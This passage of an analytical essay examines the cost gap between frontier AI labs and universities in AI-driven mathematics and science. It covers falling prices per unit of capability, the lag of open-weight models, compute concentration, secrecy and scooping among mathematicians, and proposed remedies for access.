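Britain's cybersecurity agency checked the discovery instead. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word, since the agency has its own experts and no AI model to sell. But it didn't vouch for the process, and outsiders still don't know how many attempts the models needed, what they cost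 or how much human experts contributed.

Outsiders can test some attacks without the lab revealing how they work. An outsider creates a pair of keys, publishes one, and challenges the lab to recover the secret one. If a full-size attack would still take too long for the weaknesses to pose an immediate threat, the lab could at most demonstrate them on shortened keys, which would be less convincing.

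Secrecy of this kind may also not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but points out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, delay gives people time to replace the weak algorithms, but the case for withholding the methods weakens as the delay continues.

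### Science has always had instruments that few can run

Defenders of the labs can reply that rerunning has never been the normal standard for expensive science. Physicists have only one Large Hadron Collider, and they accept its discovery of the Higgs boson although no university can build another to check. On this view, a frontier model is another costly instrument, and outsiders should judge it by its results.

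The reply is right about finished proofs. The labs are in a better position than the physicists, because anyone with enough memory can check the Riemann proof, whereas particle physicists have to trust a lot of work on detectors and data.

The comparison with particle physics is much weaker for claims about what a model can do, because physicists have ways to check results without building a second collider. Two teams with separately designed detectors, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012. Both also publish searches that find nothing, so other physicists can see how rare discoveries are. The main LHC experiments have committed to releasing much of their data some years after collecting it. In astronomy, researchers from any country can apply to use the James Webb Space Telescope, and by default the observations become public after a year.

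Frontier labs have some equivalents of these scientific checks. METR's access resembles an outside review of an instrument, and OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems resembles a published null result. Several labs also have models of similar strength, so one could test another's claims. This has happened by accident, when two labs separately found weaknesses in cryptography. But the labs are competitors and have little reason to publish such comparisons.

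A lab could let a few outside scientists test an unreleased model on problems of their own choosing without taking much away from its own researchers, because a model can serve many people at once if there are enough chips. Astronomers have to ration telescope time because a telescope can point at only one patch of sky at a time. A lab that refuses outside access may have good reasons, such as security or the risk of leaks to competitors, but they are different from the astronomers' reason.

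Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest the proprietary models that science depends on. They recommend that universities stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research and tracking where its results come from. This work would cost far less than training a model, and universities have the experts for it. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a university could have compared OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster's drafts, but it would have had to ask OpenAI for almost everything else.

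## Do falling prices and open-weight models close the gap?

Any fixed level of AI capability gets much cheaper every year, so a university will soon pay a small fraction of last year's price for what the best model could do then. But it has to keep spending more if it wants to match what a frontier lab can do now.

### How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

The best-known recent estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report from Epoch AI, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. He worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at successive dates since 2023, and the cost fell by about 47% per quarter. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, for about 30 cents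 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of a given score falls fastest right after a model first reaches it. According to a summary of Roodman and Bye's 2026 report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

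Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time, so a model that writes at great length doesn't look cheap just because each token is. They then fitted this equation to the results:

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to see. The coefficient *β*₂ is the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. For open-weight models alone, prices still fell about threefold per year after adjusting for cheaper chips. The researchers attribute this remaining fall to better algorithms. Companies can't easily charge a large markup for hosting an open-weight model, since anyone else can host it.

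Economists who work with list prices find slower price declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that prices fall by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, at constant capability and speed. Prices for individual model versions fell by only 14% a year on a simple average, and rose by about 11% when weighted by use, because two popular models had launched at promotional prices. A research group therefore has to keep switching models to benefit much from the trend, which it can't do in a four-year study that needs the same version throughout.

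*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026, August version) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token falls by about 52% a year, but that the price per completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. The 52% estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by two-thirds. The per-task finding may be compatible with Roodman's result if many buyers choose newer models that use more tokens over the cheapest one adequate for the task.

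Investors may also be subsidizing part of the fall in prices, as a reader objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. This effect seems small, at least at Anthropic, whose accounts show an operating loss of about 3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Raising prices enough to cover that loss would barely change a 13-fold fall.

### Why the best results stay expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running models through the same benchmark, regardless of their scores. It stayed roughly constant on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and rose on GPQA Diamond, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which cancelled out the cheaper computation. Running some models through the programming test once cost thousands of dollars.

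Reasoning models also give buyers a reason to spend more, because they often do better the longer they run (*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI). A lab that can spend 100 times as much on a problem may solve it where a cheaper attempt would fail. Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost $100,000 in July, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort cost the equivalent of $15 million in September. These are only two cases, too few to establish a trend, but they show how quickly the largest bill can grow. The cost of training frontier models is also rising, probably three- to fourfold a year.

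A shortage of chips could also slow the fall in prices. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Supply growth may have sped up since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

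### When would a $15 million search fit a $100,000 grant?

The price would have to fall 150-fold. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

log(150) ÷ log(*r*)

If prices fall tenfold a year, a group could afford the same search 2.2 years after OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, or in about November 2028. The table shows the results for the other rates. The fastest rate comes from CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

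| Fall in price per year | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | CatalystNeuro | 1.5 years | Early 2028 |
| 13-fold | Roodman | 2.0 years | August 2028 |
| 10-fold | Upper estimate, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2 years | November 2028 |
| 5-fold | Lower estimate, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | October 2029 |
| 3.4-fold | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 4.1 years | Autumn 2030 |
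| 2.1-fold | Zhu, per token | 6.9 years | Mid-2033 |
| None | Zhu, per completed task | No end | Never |

The rate at which prices fall affects the wait much more than the starting price does. Counting only the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes brings the tenfold date forward by about four months. If prices instead fall 75-fold a year at first, and the rate slows steadily to 4.7-fold a year after two years, as Roodman and Bye describe, the wait is about a year and a half.

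These dates may be too early for two reasons. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so the price can't start to fall until a model of that strength is on sale. Most of the faster rates also come from tests on short exam questions. Nobody has measured how the price of a search by 10,000 agents changes over time, because nobody has repeated one.

By late 2028, frontier models will have improved too. Twenty-six months before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-4o. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. If progress continues at a similar pace, a $100,000 grant in 2028 will pay for a search that was extraordinary in 2026, while the labs spend millions on problems that such a search can't solve. They will probably also have tried many of the problems it can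 solve, since OpenAI tried about 4,000 in a single project this autumn.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates of the lag compare release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis when its weights came out on November 4, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

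In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by three months on average. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months. The gap in that second period averaged 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks rather larger when measured in points than in months.

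The lag is longer for some skills:

| Measured by | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

The last two figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyber skills was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had then narrowed. The lag could widen again if developers hold back dangerous skills, as Moonshot did when it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training.

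The estimated lag of open-weight models can vary by months depending on the benchmark. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V3 almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024, because it matched Claude 3 Opus. On SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, it roughly matched GPT-4o, which had come out only seven months earlier.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or train on text that contains the questions. A scientist's new problem is more like the private tests, because developers haven't tuned their models to it.

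All these estimates also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI solved ten open problems with an internal version of Astra and put GPT-6 Astra on sale within six weeks. If six weeks is typical, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four and a half months behind the labs' internal models instead of three. The gap could be much larger, because a lab can hold a model back indefinitely.

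### Running one at a university

Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably too large for the machines most research groups have. It fits on the machine with eight B300 chips described earlier, which rents for about $470,000 a year, and leaves about 700 gigabytes for the transcripts of many users at once.

Buying is cheaper for a university that will use the machine for years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, or $38,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including the building. If the machine and its cooling draw 15 kilowatts, its share of that cost is about $570,000. Spreading that over four years and adding electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour gives about $153,000 a year, or three-quarters of the small theory group's budget. This rough estimate excludes the salary of the engineer who keeps the machine running.

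The same $153,000 would buy about 15 billion output tokens a year from Moonshot's API. To match that, the university's machine would have to generate nearly 500 tokens per second day and night. A department might keep it that busy, but a single group almost certainly wouldn't.

Open-weight models are often cheap to use. AISI compared them with closed models on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Closed models at a given level of capability also get cheaper, so this advantage may not last, as the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

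A very large search is still far beyond a university's means. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, the 300 billion output tokens of OpenAI's September effort would cost $3 million instead of $15 million, and Kimi might not have found the proof. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes took 88 hours, or about 410,000 tokens per second. To match that rate on its own hardware, a university would need more than 270 eight-chip machines if each generated 1,500 tokens per second. That is about twice as many chips as Harvard's Kempner Institute has.

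### Why everyone's gains leave the ratio alone

If a better algorithm lets every developer do twice as much with the same chips, a lab with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage. Anson Ho makes this argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In symbols, suppose that what a lab can achieve depends on its efficiency *e* times its compute *C*. The advantage of a rich lab over a poor one is then

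(*e*rich × *C*rich) ÷ (*e*poor × *C*poor)

When both labs double their efficiency, the fraction doesn't change. The poorer lab catches up only if its efficiency grows by a larger factor than its rival's, or if it gets more compute.

Ho considers three ways a poorer lab could close the gap. One is to invent better methods, as DeepSeek has done, since having fewer resources encourages efficiency. But testing ideas also takes compute, some methods help more at larger scale, and rich labs pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

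The second way to close the gap is to copy the leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, a new training run takes perhaps three months, and the leader makes further progress in that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

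Ho finds distillation, which trains one model on another's output, the most promising approach. He guesses that it cuts compute several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The savings can be larger for one narrow skill. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, and models from another family trained on R1's output scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters but only 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A leading lab can prevent distillation by withholding its best models.

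The measured lags suggest that followers close much of the gap. The compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a lab with a tenth as much would be 17 to 20 months behind if compute alone determined performance. The best open-weight models are three to four months behind on general indexes. Shared improvements in efficiency explain some of the difference, and copying and distillation probably explain much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though its GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

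A poorer lab can reach a fixed level of capability within months, particularly when it can learn from the model that got there first. To catch up with a leader that keeps improving, it would need a breakthrough the leader can't copy, much more compute, or a slowdown at the frontier. The leaders may instead speed up by using their own models for research. They could also train continuously on feedback from their many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as an area where closed labs could pull ahead.

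A university benefits from this without training anything, because it can download the follower's model. But lower prices don't narrow the gap in token budgets. When prices fall tenfold, $100,000 and $15 million each buy ten times as many tokens, so the larger budget still buys 150 times as many as the smaller one.

### Who can afford to wait

A three-month delay is serious for a group racing to be the first to solve a famous problem. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after they started, so a rival waiting for an equally strong open-weight model would still have been waiting when the proof came out.

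People who check results can usually wait, and often they don't need to, as the work on the Riemann proof showed. A year-old model is normally good enough for teaching. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single gaming chip were a year or less behind the frontier, so a student may not need a university's machine.

Whether a slightly weaker model is good enough for applied work depends on the task. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The open-weight GLM-5 scored 0.322 and cost $2.07 to evaluate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68. A hospital might well pay ten times as much for better decisions about patients, but a researcher sorting 100,000 old case reports might prefer the cheaper model, and could run it on the hospital's own machines to keep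 the records on site.

Many scientists use models that are much further behind the frontier than open-weight models are. The models in the papers that Trišović and colleagues studied were typically several years old, so those scientists would have gained little if every open-weight model had come out three months sooner.

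## Does the cost gap concentrate scientific capability in a few companies?

Frontier labs can outspend universities without controlling what universities can study. Scientific capability is concentrated only if a few companies hold most of something researchers need and others can't readily supply. This could be hardware, the best models, skilled people, or the power to decide which questions get large research efforts.

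### Hardware

The leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were probably running by then, assuming a three-month installation delay, or 12 million if the delay was six months. OpenAI had 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of those running.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
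|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| Meta's AI lab | About 1 million | 6% |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 4% |

The rows for DeepMind and Meta are based on little more than a guess that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips. Epoch AI calls all these estimates tentative. Ownership is more concentrated than use, since Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and rents much of it to others.

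Much of the AI computing power outside the frontier labs probably runs smaller companies' models and recommendation systems like Instagram's, rather than scientific research. Even a well-equipped university like the University of Texas at Austin has less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power.

The labs' share is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI describes a simple scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and keep growing at those rates:

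share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The two companies would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after just under five. Once they ran out of other people's chips to take over, they could grow only as fast as world supply. For them to keep quadrupling, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4% of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

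Chip rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and the May estimate, and Epoch AI names demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A research group with a fixed rental budget could therefore buy 23% fewer hours. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI, so even hardware owned by a competitor can go to one of the two leading labs.

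### The best models

A lab's staff can use its best model before anyone else. In the clearest known case, GPT-6 Astra, this head start lasted about six weeks, enough time for 11 searches in a row, each as long as the one that settled Navier–Stokes.

Some outsiders get early access by invitation. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge is a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, discloses that OpenAI has let him use some models before their release, typically by only a few days. It also gives him free access to its Pro models after release, but has never paid him. One disclosure can't show how OpenAI chooses its testers. But if labs mostly invite famous mathematicians, early access goes to people who already have plenty of advantages.

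Labs hold models back for several reasons. A model may be unfinished, as OpenAI's was when it solved Navier–Stokes. It may be dangerous, as with Claude Mythos 5.2, because a model that finds security weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. Withholding a model also prevents competitors from distilling it.

Companies withhold methods as well as models. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest often keeps work on AI proofs secret. The magazine gives the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later. Journals are slow to publish, so secrecy may explain only part of the delay.

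Outsiders usually can't tell how much weight a lab gave to safety and how much to business, because both can favour the same decision. Whatever the lab's reasons, a university cryptographer who isn't on the list of vetted users doesn't get access.

### Skilled people

Chesterman and Loy see the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a sign that the frontier of discovery is moving away from universities. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the prize for their work on protein structures at Google DeepMind. But the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, so a university could still compete in that field.

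The figures for AI researchers are mixed too, since the earlier shift of new PhDs towards industry may have reversed.

In mathematics, the loss of talent to AI companies is mostly a prediction. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin expects that talented young people will leave the field because they no longer believe they add anything, and that AI companies will hire them. Tasmin gives no numbers, and the opposite could happen if mathematicians avoid the companies, as the essay urges.

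Capability can also shift to companies without anyone changing jobs. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then learned to prove theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for its work. A university group is no longer needed to build a machine that proves theorems, though Gowers still thinks it is worth studying how people prove them.

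### Rumours and open science

OpenAI launched its search for a Navier–Stokes proof because of a rumour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained on X, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Live Science. OpenAI says it later offered to publish jointly with Buckmaster and Alpöge. There is a separate dispute over whether OpenAI benefited from their drafts.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, based his warning about such rumours on the argument, posted on Mastodon on September 8, that AI has made it much harder for mathematicians to recognise a promising problem (Tao, 2026). They used to judge this partly by difficulty, but AI can now solve many hard problems and not others, with no clear boundary between the two. The boundary is hard to find because the models keep changing and companies don't disclose their failures or how they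 reached their solutions.

Good problems have therefore become a scarce resource, and whoever finds one has more reason to keep it quiet until the project has had time to develop. Tao wrote that mathematicians would reverse centuries of open science if they responded by hiding promising directions.

Let *B* be what a researcher gains from discussing an unfinished idea, such as advice or a collaborator. Let *p* be the chance that someone else uses the idea to finish first, and *L* the loss to the researcher if that happens. Discussing the idea is worthwhile if

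*B* > *p* × *L*

AI raises *p* by making it cheaper to finish someone else's work. Tasmin describes a current project that would take another mathematician three to six months and about 70 pages to write up. Few people would bother, and colleagues would think badly of anyone who did. A frontier model might do the same for perhaps $200 in tokens. Three to six months of an American postdoc's time costs $30,000 to $60,000, so if Tasmin's guess is right, taking the idea has become 150 to 300 times cheaper.

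At $200, however, any rival could pose the same threat as a frontier lab. Only a search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort requires a company's resources. Cheaper models could therefore narrow the gap between labs and universities while making researchers more secretive.

University of Oxford mathematician András Juhász points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that scooping is nothing new. He writes that he always thinks twice before discussing ongoing projects. Some listeners give helpful advice, but others pursue the idea themselves, sometimes after forgetting where they heard it. He stresses that he is not excusing OpenAI's alleged conduct, but he thinks it is too flattering to picture an open community whose members rarely scoop one another.

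The public also benefits from getting a result sooner. OpenAI may have brought the Navier–Stokes proof forward by months, or by years if Buckmaster and Alpöge had got stuck. But less openness would slow work on many other problems, and even a modest decline in sharing could do more harm than one early proof does good. Companies would also lose rumours that help them choose which problems to try, although OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems in its October project, so it can also find targets without them.

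Nobody in this debate has measured whether mathematicians are sharing less. Tao himself wrote only that the incentives "may now be pointing" towards secrecy.

### Who chooses the questions?

Three days after OpenAI announced its proof, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration. Tao, one of the signatories, posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark.

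The medallists see a famous problem as a measure of how well mathematicians understand the area around it. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until they could teach them to students. A company that wants a quick announcement may leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, and mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy a rich source of new ideas.

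More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tao also signed, which marked a change of mood. Only a few months earlier, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 2026). Less than a week before the declaration, he had proposed that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions (Tao, 2026).

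Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. On this view, a machine that answers every question is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

Most of the medallists' argument doesn't depend on who owns the models. Even if every university had its own frontier model, professors could still produce theorems faster than anyone could understand them. The declaration discusses concentration only near the end, where the signatories write that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

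The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is more direct about control. It describes a threat to the autonomy of mathematics and warns that research questions may take priority because they are amenable to AI. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry is so interested in theorems because it regards proving them as a key to more general reasoning. A company with that aim has reason to prefer problems with a clear right answer, even if mathematicians consider other problems more important.

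In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Marco Gualtieri (2026) of the University of Toronto says an "AI cartel" is apparently seeking "the privatization of all scientific inquiry". He says the companies want to sell research as a service, through subscriptions and proprietary software on vast computer clusters. He contrasts them with projects he calls government-sponsored, such as the Apollo programme and Bell Labs. But Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, so private control of important research is older than he suggests.

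Anyone can use the published proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, as well as the manuscripts OpenAI released in October. But the labs control the models that produced them and decide what those models work on. OpenAI could assign 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes without asking a funding agency or a panel of mathematicians. The problems themselves still came from outside the labs. The Clay Mathematics Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list of prize problems in 2000, and Erdős posed his problems long before anyone built a language model.

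Juhász objects to protecting a familiar way of working when doing so harms the public. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but refuse because they value the slow process of running experiments. Some mathematicians have suggested keeping AI away from certain problems, and he asks them to explain how the public would benefit. He argues that solving the problems sooner is good if they matter, and that otherwise mathematicians will have to explain why anyone should fund their work on them.

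This is a strong argument against a ban, but the 25 medallists did not call for one. Juhász also assumes that a model produces a proof people can read, so they can study its techniques. He wrote in October, and a month later Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as code, so the public had the answer long before they could understand the proof.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, doesn't think this concentration should worry mathematicians much. In Proofs and Prompts, he argues that they have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, and can build on formally verified machine proofs in the same way. He works for one of the companies in question, but he is right about past practice.

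M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they don't criticize universities enough. Universities hire people based on their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. In the same Proofs and Prompts article, he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Gowers declined to sign for a different reason. Some mathematicians want to understand a subject so they can solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he didn't want to tell either group that its motives were wrong.

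### The case that no company is in control

Frontier labs compete hard with one another. Within three months, OpenAI settled Navier–Stokes, Alpöge at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, and both companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Google DeepMind has its own system for Erdős problems. The price of a fixed level of capability falls several-fold a year on most estimates, whereas we would expect a cartel to keep prices high. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same price for their best models, but close competitors often match each other's prices.

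Universities can also catch up with much of what the labs have. The best open-weight models are about three to four months behind on general tests. Once someone publishes a proof, other researchers can build on it without using any model.

Mathematicians who use AI may still control the most important decisions. In October, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a paper on the field's future, which Tao (2026) introduced in his blog post *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. The academy expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and judging whether AI results are reliable. It also lists access to AI as a priority.

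Cheap models might even reduce inequality between universities. An anonymous American mathematician makes this case in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), with the example of two doctoral students. One belongs to an active group with a prominent adviser, good funding and frequent visitors. The other works on a less fashionable problem, has few people to ask for help, and may finish with fewer papers and supporters. When both apply for jobs, a committee may attribute the whole difference to merit.

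An isolated student can use a model to get some of the help they lack. They can get background to a paper, suggestions of possible connections, and answers to elementary questions, which they can repeat without embarrassment. They still have to check the answers, and a model can't provide a grant, a secure job or the judgement of an excellent mentor.

Whether such help narrows the gap depends on how it combines with the support students already have. Suppose the well-connected student has 10 units of support and the isolated student has 2, a ratio of five to one.

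| Effect of AI | Well-connected student | Isolated student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Adds 8 to each | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Doubles each | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Triples the first, doubles the second | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |

Explanations of background material probably work like the added 8, because a student with a good adviser gains less from them. A team of agents is closer to a multiplier, because it is most useful to someone who already knows which problem to give it. The situation in the last row could occur if a richer group bought a stronger model. The anonymous mathematician acknowledges this risk and adds that departments might respond to easier research by expecting more papers or relying more on pedigree.

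Chesterman and Loy also think AI could give researchers at poorer institutions help with programming, statistics and experimental design that only elite laboratories used to have. But some of these researchers lack reliable electricity or internet access, and most models work best in English. Neither article reports any measurement of whether AI has narrowed the gap between institutions.

### The "token divide"

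Some writers on public policy fear that AI will increase inequality throughout society. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that falling prices alone won't close a growing gap in access to AI. Nicol Turner Lee, who like Wheeler is a scholar at the Brookings Institution, warned of an "AI chasm" at an event in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

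In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Kevin Frazier (2026) of the University of Texas School of Law uses "tokenocracy" to mean a country in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets. He points out that landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't. Large law firms are now developing their own AI models, which could widen that gap. He also cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time, which suggests the same technology could help tenants if they had access to it.

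Cost and inexperience are both barriers. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that the most advanced users also have more technical knowledge and hundreds of hours of practice with tools that change every few weeks. A free subscription would not give a newcomer that experience.

Some evidence of a divide already exists. Frazier cites Washington Post reporting that people in richer areas use AI more. But much of the harm he describes is still a prediction, and his main example, a restaurant owner facing a landlord, an insurer and a competitor that all use AI, is hypothetical.

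Unequal access to AI models affects science differently from lawsuits. In a lawsuit, a tenant can be worse off because the landlord has a better model, even if the tenant's own model has improved. In science, a group that could never have afforded to produce a proof can still use it once a lab publishes it. But researchers compete for priority, jobs and grants, so unequal access could harm individual careers even while it speeds up the growth of knowledge.

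### What the cost gap explains

The most concentrated capability today is running a very large search with a model that nobody else can use. Money is only part of the reason, because even a university with a billion-dollar endowment can't buy access to a lab's internal model.

Other forms of concentration are less certain:

| Possible concentration | Current evidence | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
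| Hardware | Five labs probably had under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A majority is a forecast. | Newer estimates of their share |
| Best models | Labs have exclusive early use, for about six weeks in the clearest case. | Dates on which labs first used each model internally |
| Skilled people | AI researchers moved to industry until about 2020. An exodus of mathematicians is a forecast. | Counts of mathematicians who join AI companies |
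| Choice of questions | Labs choose the targets of the largest searches. Control over the whole field is a forecast. | Academics moving towards or away from problems that AI can solve |

The fear that researchers will stop sharing ideas and the hope that AI will help weaker departments are also forecasts. A survey could test the fear by asking mathematicians which projects they now keep private, but it would also have to ask about their habits before 2026, which they may not remember accurately. The hope is easier to test because publication and hiring records go back decades.

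## What could narrow the gap?

Proposals for narrowing the gap range from public supercomputers to free ChatGPT accounts. They differ in how much access a research group gets, which of the four kinds it gets, and who controls it.

| Remedy | What one group gets | Kind of access | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Usually about four good chips for some months, at most about 160 for a year | Running open-weight models, training small and medium-sized ones | Governments and review panels |
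| Free accounts from AI companies | Accounts that normally cost $240 to $2,400 per person per year | Using released models | The companies |
| A shared facility like a telescope | Whatever governments will pay for | Running and training models | Governments and committees of scientists |
| Disclosure of resources | Information only | None | Authors, journals and funders |
| A legal right to test models | Supervised tests | Using unreleased models | A regulator |

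### Public computing in the United States

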